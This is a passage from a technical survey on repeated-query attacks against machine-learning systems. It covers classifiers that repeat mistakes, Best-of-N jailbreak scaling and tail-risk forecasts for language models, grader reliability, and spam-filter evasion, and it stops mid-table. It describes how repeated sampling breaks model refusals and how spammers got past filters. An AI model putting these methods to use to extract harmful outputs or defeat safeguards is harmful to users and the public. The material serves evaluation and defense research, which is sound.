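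The true requirement is about ten times stricter than the formula implies. The formula assumes that every search takes the average time, which is a poor approximation when many searches would outlast the deployment. An attacker who needs 30,000 tries but has only 10,000 causes no errors, yet the formula in effect counts him as causing minus 20,000, which offsets the errors caused by luckier attackers. If r is below 1/m, the formula gives a negative result.

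Goodfellow's paper doesn't give the exact expectation, but it follows from his description of the attack. The model gets input number j wrong if the attacker has found a mistake by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − r)ʲ. Averaging this over all m inputs gives

expected share of errors = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)ᵐ) / (rm).

The last two columns of this table, for 10,000 inputs, come from this calculation and not from his paper:

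| Error rate r | Average tries to first mistake | Goodfellow's formula | Exact expected share of errors | Chance of finding no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 99.5% | 99.5% | below 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 500 | 95.0% | 95.0% | below 0.1% |
| 0.02% | 5,000 | 50.0% | 56.8% | 14% |
| 0.0105% | 9,500 | 5% | 38% | 35% |
| 0.00103% | 97,000 | below zero | 5% | 90% |

At the error rate r where Goodfellow's formula gives 5%, the exact figure is 38%. The exact figure falls to 5% when r is near 10⁻⁵. That 5% is an average. About nine attackers in ten find no errors, and the tenth gets wrong answers to about half of his inputs, so the owner of a single system faces about a one-in-ten chance of a serious failure.

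Confirming such a low error rate is also hard. A model that makes no errors on 10,000 test images could still have an r of 0.03%, and an attacker who sends it 10,000 inputs would then get wrong answers on 68% of them on average. To rule out an r above 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 test images without a mistake. Even an r of 10⁻⁵ offers less protection as the attacker sends more inputs, and over ten million inputs the attacker would get wrong answers on 99% of them on average.

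Part of a measured error rate may be useless to an attacker. If an image is mislabeled in the test set and the model classifies it correctly, it counts as a test error but gives the attacker nothing to exploit. This makes little difference at ordinary error rates. If half of a 2% test error came from faulty labels, finding an error to repeat would take 100 tries instead of 50, and the model would still be wrong on 99% of the attacker's 10,000 inputs.

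### Models that answer at random

The attack depends on the model making the same mistake every time, so one possible defence is to randomize its answers. For each input x, the model draws its answer from a fixed probability distribution. If that answer is wrong with probability r_x, an attacker who repeats x indefinitely gets an error rate of r_x instead of 100%.

Goodfellow shows that randomizing the model's answers achieves little. If the correct class is not the model's most likely answer for some input, another class is more probable. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the correct class has a probability below one half. An attacker who finds this input can make the model wrong more than half the time by repeating it. For example, if a till reads bagged avocados as onions with 70% probability, the shopper gets the discount on about seven visits out of ten. Randomness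 can keep the attacker's success rate below 50% only if the most likely answer is correct for every input.

The search does become harder. The first mistake may be a fluke, so the attacker has to estimate r_x for each input he tries and decide whether to use the best one so far or keep looking. Success is also harder to measure. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that a fixed set of adversarial examples no longer means much for such a classifier, because it may label the same input correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

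Randomness in a model can help an attacker who needs only one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a model labels an input correctly with probability p, independently on each attempt, it gets the input right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.95 and 50 attempts, that is 7.7%. A deterministic model with 95% accuracy also fails on 5% of inputs, but it always labels the other 95% correctly, however often the attacker sends them.

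Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, the method Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used for their certificates. It adds random noise to n copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the majority answer. To simulate repeated predictions, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and divided the results into groups of n. They compared this random version with one that used the same noise every time. Against an attacker who only resends the image and needs one error, the random version was less robust at every n they tried, including the original method's 100.

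In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow says that a random model that doesn't repeat the same mistake on the same input is better for security. This appears to contradict the other source, but the two are about different attackers. Compare a fixed model that always fails on the same 2% of inputs with an idealised random model that has a 2% chance of failing on any input. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible gets an error rate of nearly 100% from the fixed model and 2% from the random one. An attacker who needs to get a single file past a malware detector once has a 2% chance against the fixed model, no matter how often he tries, and a 64% chance within 50 tries against the random one.

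Real random models don't spread their errors this evenly, so the first attacker can usually do much better than 2%. Lucas and colleagues also question whether randomness makes these defences resist altered images. For two of the three defences they examined, fixing the noise made almost no difference. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and uses an image-generating model to remove it, along with any adversarial changes. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern. Randomness therefore seemed to help DiffPure, though two patterns provided most of the benefit.

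### Models that can abstain

Abstention lowers r, the rate of wrong answers, but doesn't change the argument. The network that read house numbers for Google gave wrong answers to 4.0% of images without a confidence threshold and to about 1.9% with one. An attacker would therefore need about 52 tries on average to find an error, instead of 25. Over 10,000 inputs, the share answered wrongly would fall from 99.8% to 99.5%.

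To stop the attack, a fixed model would have to abstain on every input it would otherwise get wrong. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with this standard. Each model had to label a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers could study the model's code and parameters and submit any picture, as long as human judges agreed unanimously on what it showed. A single wrong label would defeat the model, but abstaining carried no penalty. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required perfect accuracy on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures. The first model to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool.

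A warm-up round with a few fixed attacks showed that a model can score perfectly on clean pictures and still fail under attack. The contest's code repository, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists scores for models that could abstain on a fifth of the pictures. A standard network trained on ImageNet scored 100% on clean pictures, but 1.6% and 4.0% under two attacks that slightly changed the pixels. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered an adversarially trained model that scored 100% under every attack in the warm-up. The organisers wrote that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest, but the repository lists no results from that contest. The warm-up attacks were fixed in advance, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model would have survived attackers who could study it first.

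### Attackers who need one particular answer

A targeted attacker has to search for longer because only some errors are useful to him. As a rough adjustment, Goodfellow divides the error rate, r, by the number of classes, k. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, with 2% error and ten classes, the useful error rate is 0.2%, so the attacker needs about 500 tries to find a useful mistake and still gets his chosen answer for 95% of 10,000 inputs. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and an error rate of 10%, the search would take about 10,000 tries, which the contest's test set is still large enough to allow. In speech recognition, every possible sentence counts as a class. This makes k so large that Goodfellow doesn't consider the attack very effective, even against an undefended model.

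Errors aren't spread evenly over the classes, although dividing by k assumes they are. An attacker who wants one breed of terrier classified as another will probably succeed much sooner than the formula suggests, while one who wants a kettle classified as a terrier may never succeed. The inputs available to the attacker also matter. An intruder succeeds if the system mistakes him for anyone with access, so a longer access list makes his task easier, but he can only present his own face.

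Random answers protect better against targeted attacks. If the attacker's chosen class is the model's most likely answer to an input, its probability must be at least 1/k, where k is the number of classes, but it needn't be above one half. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it could be as low as 10%.

### Whether fewer errors make a model secure

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that if a defence raises the test error, researchers should assume that it makes the system less secure. They argue that a classifier which makes mistakes over a larger volume of the input space should only be easier to attack. They advise reducing errors, both on ordinary images and on images with noise and other random changes. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with this part and wrote an alternative view in his own subsection.

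He objects that the volume of errors usually doesn't matter. Ordinary use depends on how often people run into errors, and security depends on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. His example is the fast gradient sign method. The altered images it produces have zero volume in the space of possible inputs, yet undefended models misclassify most of them, and anyone with the formula can find them. In the 2019 agenda he adds that reducing r doesn't defend against repetition unless r reaches zero. He calls any fixed model a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point.

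Some evidence favours Gilmer and colleagues. Errors may be easy to find because there are too many of them, as *Adversarial Spheres* and Ford and colleagues argued. Ford and colleagues extend their noise argument to boundaries of any shape using a theorem showing that, for a given error rate in noise, a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from a typical noisy copy of an image. Five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet came close to this limit, so pushing their errors much farther away required making fewer of them. For CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of adversarial training to lower error rates in noise.

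By the same theorem, this remedy requires a very large reduction in error. A model with a 1% error rate in noise would have to reduce that rate to below two in a million to double the limit.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a clearer difference between the two kinds of error. They used a controlled visual task where the true boundary between the classes was known, and approximated training on unlimited data. The remaining test errors tended to lie close to that boundary, on images that people would also find difficult. Adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. A test score may therefore reveal little about them, which supports Goodfellow. But training with random noise removed most of these errors, which fits the view of Gilmer and colleagues. The result also suggests that the test set attack has a limit,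 because if a very accurate model's only test errors are on borderline images, an attacker who needs a clear picture of something may have no use for them.

Gilmer and colleagues claim that a higher r is worse than a lower one, and Goodfellow claims that no r above zero is low enough. The exact formula is consistent with both claims. The best conventional CIFAR-10 model of 2018 has an error rate of 1.6%, and the adversarially trained model from 2024 has one of about 6%. The attacker needs 62 tries on average against the first model and 17 against the second, so the robust model is easier to attack. But over 10,000 inputs the share of wrong answers rises only from 99.4% to 99.8%, a difference hardly any owner would care about. Goodfellow accepts that defences which increase r slightly hurt performance under this attack. Reducing r helps substantially only when the expected search is about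 as long as the deployment.

In slides for a later talk, Gilmer wrote that for machine learning to work well, "we need to drop the iid assumption". The benchmarks he listed alongside this statement test models on corrupted images and natural changes of distribution, so he was dropping the assumption of identical distribution, but not necessarily that of independence.

### A guarded door and an online detector

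The practical value of a lower error rate depends on what a failed attempt costs the attacker. Goodfellow's examples of a guarded door with face recognition and an online detector of fake images lie at opposite ends of this scale. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure ends in the attacker's arrest with probability q. If he keeps trying until one or the other happens, his chance of success is

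s / (s + (1 − s)q).

If an intruder's glasses fool the door 1% of the time and half of all failures lead to arrest, his chance of eventually getting in is about 2%. Cutting the glasses' success rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to about 0.2%. Almost any reduction in errors reduces break-ins by the same proportion, so Gilmer and colleagues' advice is right for this door.

For someone uploading fake pictures from anonymous accounts, q is zero and the formula gives 100% whatever s is. He needs about 100 uploads on average if the detector passes 1% of fakes, and about 1,000 if it passes 0.1%. With this tenfold improvement in the detector, he needs more time and accounts, which may deter someone with little to gain but doesn't stop a determined propagandist. Goodfellow is right about this case, and also about the door if the intruder can practise on his own copy of the system.

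Gilmer and colleagues doubt that patterned glasses would be the intruder's best choice. He has to get past the guard as well as the camera, and a good prosthetic disguise might fool both. They suggest that the guard could compare each visitor's face with the photograph of the person the system has matched. This check improves security without changing r, because most of the model's errors would be useless to an intruder who also had to resemble the person he was mistaken for.

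### Whether repetition really breaks independence

One could object that the test set attack doesn't violate independence, because copies of a single point are trivially i.i.d. On this view, the attack is only an extreme change of distribution, which research on changed distributions already covers.

This describes the later inputs correctly, but it leaves out that the attacker chose the point because of the model's earlier answers, which makes the sequence as a whole dependent. Before the attack starts, the probability that the CIFAR-10 classifier with 2% error will get the second answer wrong is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. If the first answer is wrong, that probability rises to 100%, because the attacker will send the same image again. If the answers were independent, the first would not change the probability that the second is wrong.

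The difference matters because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, engineers have no fixed distribution to train for when the attack depends on the defender's model. Two classifiers with the same error rate r make different mistakes, so the attack will settle on a different image for each. If the owner corrects the mistake, the attacker searches again and needs about 1/r tries to find another. At r = 2%, that is about 50 tries, so if the owner needed 1,000 repeats to notice and fix each mistake, about 95% of the model's answers would still be wrong.

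The objection is right that a model that withstood every possible change of distribution would also withstand this attack, but only a model that made no mistakes could do that. Existing guarantees against changed distributions are much weaker because they cover only some starting points. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's certificate left 51% of ImageNet test images uncovered, and an attacker who can choose the starting point needs only one mistake among them.

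## Studies of many attempts against language models

The test set attack works because a fixed classifier makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually answers the same request differently each time. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how varied the draws are. With *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the most probable token, so repeating a request should repeat the answer.

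When a model samples its answers, a request has some probability p of getting a harmful answer, and a single test shows only one sample. If a model trained to refuse harmful requests still gives a harmful answer to one of them 1% of the time (p = 1%), somebody who sends that request 100 times in separate conversations has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. This is the same "Nag Factor" that affects randomised classifiers.

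Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single answer can hide. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any tricks, to five small open models, and used another model to grade the answers. The table compares one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1:

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
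|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tied after one answer were ten points apart after 10,000. Some of the increase may come from the grader's mistakes, which also add up as answers accumulate. But if those mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, the last row implies that they affected at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers.

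*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger commercial model of the time, answered 0.6% of harmful requests on one attempt and 78% within 10,000 attempts. An input that had succeeded once worked again about 20% of the time. Such an input is less reliable than one that fools a fixed classifier, but an attacker needs on average only about five more tries with it to get another harmful answer.

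### Failures that appear only at scale

Rare failures turn up in large deployments even if nobody repeats a request. Suppose each query fails with probability p = 10⁻⁵. A test of 1,000 queries then has about a 1% chance of finding any failures. A million queries in deployment will produce about ten failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is below one in 20,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about events that developers never observe before release.

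An average failure rate doesn't show whether every query fails occasionally or a few fail every time, a difference that matters to an attacker here as it did with randomised classifiers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore sample or calculate many possible answers to each query. They call the probability that a query produces a given unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, they define three measures of risk:

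- *Worst-query risk* is the largest of the pᵢ.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose pᵢ exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one bad answer if someone sends each query once, which is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

Aggregate risk can be high when worst-query risk is tiny. If 300,000 queries each have a p of 10⁻⁵, the aggregate risk is 95%.

### Forecasting the worst query

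A developer can test perhaps a thousand queries and wants to know about the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the top end of many distributions takes one of three shapes. They assume the one called Gumbel. For this shape, if S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

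log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so it equals −(log n + b)/a. Since a is negative, this score rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁵. The straight line means that the size of p's exponent shrinks by the same ratio with each tenfold increase in queries, from 6 to 5, then to 4.17 and 3.47. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10⁻³·⁴⁷, or about 0.03%, which is 34 times the value for the worst of 1,000.

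To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Sampling answers to all of them would have taken a lot of compute, so they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer per substance, which takes a single pass through the model. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with their base models.

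The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk, which gives a developer false confidence, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, against 2.4 for the baseline. If this average covers the same forecasts as the accuracy figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so any single forecast is weak evidence. Larger tests improved accuracy, with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

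In simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries, the method's forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method predicted whether the worst query would elicit useful instructions more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary use by varying the standing instructions that businesses give a model and asking the model multiple-choice questions about matters such as avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

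All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. This is the i.i.d. assumption again, applied to elicitation probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. In the example above, an attacker who draws 100,000 queries from the tested distribution can expect his best one to work about 0.03% of the time. If the provider doesn't block repeats, sending that query 10,000 more times gives him a 97% chance of success. The forecast of worst-query risk covers this attack. But if he rewrites his best query based on the model's answers, he is no longer drawing from the tested distribution and the forecast doesn't apply.

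Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. The ten-score fit is also sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to deployments a thousand times as large as the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make models easier to forecast by including the forecast in training. It randomly divides each set of training tasks into a small set for the forecast and a large one that stands in for deployment, so the two sets are again alike.

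### Measuring very small probabilities

These forecasts rely on elicitation probabilities that may be too small to measure by ordinary sampling. If the elicitation probability p is 10⁻⁴, a sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no failures. Angell and colleagues therefore use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so a harmful answer that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average weight over all sampled answers, with harmless ones counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of p, provided that the altered model can produce every answer the original can.

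On their benchmarks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but most outside testers don't. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another method for single rare events and suggests using its estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

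Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use only the model's inputs and outputs, and vary the query instead of the answer. They define a distribution of artificial prompts, draw a batch, and keep those with the most extreme answers. They then generate similar prompts whose answers are no less extreme, and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, and half of the prompts after three rounds produce answers past the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they found and measured rare cases of excessively long output in ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

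The result applies only to the artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as the rate in deployment. It changes when they use a different model to generate the prompts. Developers can get closer to real traffic with methods like OpenAI's Deployment Simulation (Williams and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those it has in use. Eshra and colleagues note that this method loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. Such a rate also describes users who each have an ordinary conversation, so it doesn't show how quickly success would rise for someone who keeps trying.

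### Why the average falls more slowly than its parts

The curve of success against number of attempts is easy to misread. If attempts on one request are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. This chance falls exponentially, shrinking by the same fraction with each further attempt. But Hughes and colleagues, and an earlier study of models solving mathematical problems, found that the average failure rate over many requests followed a *power law*, falling roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b.

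Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. Suppose the success probabilities of different requests are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts k | Request with p = 50% still unbroken | Request with p = 1% still unbroken | Average over all requests |
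|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The easy requests break almost at once. After k attempts, most of the unbroken requests have a p below about 1/k, and in this example such requests make up about 1/k of all requests. The average falls slowly because it increasingly reflects the hardest requests.

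Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version: if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the average failure rate eventually falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, and under mild conditions the reverse also holds. (They state this for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the average failure rate once success is high.) The even spread is the case b = 1. In data from Hughes and colleagues on 159 harmful requests, the failure rate for each request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the theory predicts. One model, Llama 3 8B, showed no power law in its average failure rate. It had no group of very resistant requests, and every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts.

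An evaluator who ignores these differences between requests can overestimate or underestimate how often requests break. In the example, the average p is 50%, and an evaluator who assumed that every request had this p would predict that only 0.1% survive ten attempts, when 9.1% do. Estimating each p separately from a small test can lead to the opposite error. A request with p = 0.2% has an 82% chance of surviving 100 attempts, after which the evaluator would record its p as zero and predict that it never breaks, although it has an 86% chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts.

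Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a distribution to all the requests together to avoid both errors. They assume that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 that includes the even spread. One of its parameters, α, plays the part of b. If F(n) is the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts each, then for larger N

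F(N) ≈ F(n) · (n/N)^α.

With α = 0.4, for example, if 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, about 8% are still unbroken after 1,000. The researchers tried this on 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the *attack success rate* after 1,000, which is the share of requests broken by then. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points when they estimated each request separately.

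They also found that the attack that is more successful on the first attempt may not stay more successful over many attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

### Whether the power law is real

Several papers in 2026 reached different conclusions about how far such curves can be extended. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a power law in some conditions and a much faster, exponential fall in failures in others, especially when a strong attack meets a weaker model. They attribute the difference to the most resistant requests. The power law continues if some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, but an exponential factor eventually takes over if every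 request has a p above some floor.

If success probabilities are spread evenly from 1% to 100% instead of from 0% to 100%, the average probability that all k attempts fail is 0.99ᵏ/(k + 1) instead of 1/(k + 1). After ten attempts, this is 8.2% instead of 9.1%. After 1,000 attempts, it is about one in 23 million, compared with one in 1,000 under the power law.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both parts of this account. It argues that no fixed power law exists for the five open models it tested, which have 3 to 9 billion parameters. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Doubling the attempts breaks 7% of the requests that had resisted so far when the exponent is 0.1, and 75% when it is 2. The paper derives this rise from a model in which success probabilities roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which has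 fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution.

Biroli attributes the exponential fall to the size of the benchmark. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once attempts on the others have succeeded, the average follows that request's exponential curve. In random subsets of his 400 requests, the exponential fall began later when the subset was larger, as this explanation predicts. For one small model, the fall began between about 100 and 1,000 attempts under a lenient grader and had not begun by 10,000 under a stricter one.

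Biroli's formula was more accurate than that of Feng and colleagues for long extrapolations from his own data. When he fitted each formula to at most 100 attempts and extended it to 10,000, his estimate of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and theirs by 1.7 to 1.9. But on one of the two models, the formulas were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and Feng and colleagues had claimed only a tenfold extrapolation. His finite-benchmark argument gives good reason to doubt that an exponential curve shows a real floor, but it doesn't prove that no model has one. The formulas differ mainly in how many requests have a p near zero, which is the hardest thing to learn from any test.

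### Attempt budgets and graders

All of these curves depend on which answers are judged harmful, and with thousands of answers per request, the judge is usually another model. Biroli had two such graders score the same answers. One flagged 4.4% of them as unsafe and the other 0.3%. In a blind check, people found that only 14% of the first grader's flags on one model were harmful, compared with 79% of the second's.

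Grader errors matter more when attempts are repeated, because a request counts as broken if the grader mistakes even one refusal for a success. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of refusals, about 63% of requests will have at least one false success after 100 attempts, even if the model refuses every time.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured success of repeated requests can depend heavily on the grader. In an experiment reported in October 2026, the researchers sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% under all three graders. With 100 answers, it was 100% under a check for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model with detailed instructions. The check for phrases also passed incoherent text. One of the researchers read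 the answers and put the rate at about 42%, which he called an informal estimate. Under every grader, repeated requests broke a model that had refused all of them the first time.

The same study compared eight attacks on three small models. One attack had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when the researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but the lowest, 2.7%, when they used the language-model grader. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers they checked only translated the request.

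The ranking of two attacks also reversed when the number of attempts changed. On the model Vicuna, an attack that used one fixed template scored 32% with a single answer per request, while one that repeatedly revised its prompt scored 64% with up to 25. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five answers per request, the template scored 66% and the revising attack 16%. They caution that they had also cut the revising attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. They do not claim that the results are statistically significant, and with 50 requests, the choice of requests alone gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

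*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends that researchers fix the number of attempts before a test and report success at several attempt limits. Otherwise, after seeing the results, they can choose the limit that suits their conclusion. It also recommends that they describe how the attempts relate to one another, since near-copies, independent variations and attempts that build on earlier answers produce different curves of success against number of attempts.

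## Attacks observed on deployed systems

Researchers ran the attacks described so far, usually on their own copies of a model. People who send spam, write malware or stream films illegally choose their own methods, and few of them publish the results. Records of their activity contain many unusual inputs. There is much less evidence that they search for a working input by studying a model's answers, as researchers do in laboratory attacks.

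### Spam filters and the words that get past them

Spam provides the oldest record. By 2003, many people were using filters that learned from word counts. The most popular kind, *naive Bayes*, starts with the overall odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio for each word:

P(spam | words) / P(legitimate | words) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × ∏ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate).

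The filter blocks a message if the odds that it is spam exceed a threshold. A spammer can't easily remove the words that sell his product, but he can add others. If the odds are 1,000 times the threshold, adding three words that are each ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam will get the message through.

Spammers soon tried this. Paul Graham, a programmer who had popularised these filters, reported in August 2003 that spam designed to beat them had begun to appear, but his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam (Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*). He had argued earlier that spammers couldn't guess which words, such as friends' names, were innocent for a particular person. His figure comes from one person's mail, and a filter shared by thousands of people can't rely on words particular to one of them.

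Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, classified the tricks spammers were using by 2004. Most of these tricks kept the filter from recognising words, rather than exploiting its statistics. Spammers split words with spaces, swapped letters or hid text in the formatting. Wittel and Wu did not count how often each trick occurred or succeeded.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks that Graham-Cumming demonstrated in 2004 on POPFile, his own spam filter. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message without learning which versions arrived, and only 0.04% of the versions got through. In the second, he put a remote image in each message so that he could detect when the recipient's software loaded it. He used this feedback to train a second filter on the words that had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he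 had a small set of words that could get spam through.

The second attack breaks the independence assumption much as the test set attack does, except that the spammer has to keep his advertisement in the message. Graham-Cumming called it impractical, and users could stop it by turning off remote images. He showed what a spammer could do but had not observed one doing it.

Tests of attacks without feedback gave different results for different filters. Wittel and Wu added common English words to one short spam message and made 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 50 added words, the SpamBayes filter was unsure about 984 of the versions, and with 100 it accepted 943 as legitimate. Another filter, CRM114, blocked every version. Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to the test because the messages had very little header information, which most filters use. The results vary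 too much to support a general claim about how easy spam filters were to fool.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all methods for learning from data assumed that the learner's activities did not affect the source of the data. They instead modeled a spammer who responds to the filter. Legitimate and spam messages start out as i.i.d. draws from two distributions, but the spammer can then alter his messages. Each change has a cost, and he gains a fixed amount for each spam message the filter accepts. He looks for the least costly set of changes that gets a message through, and makes them only if they cost less than he gains.

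Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. They set the value of a delivered message at 20 and the cost of each added word at 1, so the simulated spammer could afford up to 20 words. The table gives the number of spam messages missed when blocking a legitimate message cost the filter's owner ten times as much as missing a spam:

| Spammer's action | Naive Bayes | Filter that anticipates the spammer |
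|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Under attack, the ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The filter that anticipated the changes did as well against added words as the ordinary filter did without an attack. But both sides had far more information than they would in practice. The spammer knew the ordinary filter's exact parameters, though not that the filter had changed, and the improved filter was built using the spammer's costs and strategy.

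Dalvi and colleagues then let the spammer and the filter take turns. When the spammer could only add words, the two never settled into a stable pattern. Words that he overused became signs of spam, so he dropped them. The filter then learned again to treat them as innocent, and he started using them again.

The same study also tested filters under an ordinary change of distribution. Filters trained on one collection of e-mail and tested on another did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection. On this data, a spammer who knew the filter was far more damaging and could defeat it completely. Dalvi and colleagues explain that methods for handling gradual change don't solve their problem because they allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself.

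### What a spammer gains by probing

Spammers don't know a filter's parameters, but they may be able to open an account behind it and see which messages arrive. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much this access would help them. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages that different users received in the first eight days of May. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used *maximum entropy*, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a figure that is high partly because users made mistakes and disagreed about what counts as spam.

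The table shows how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of test messages he needs to find those words:

| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
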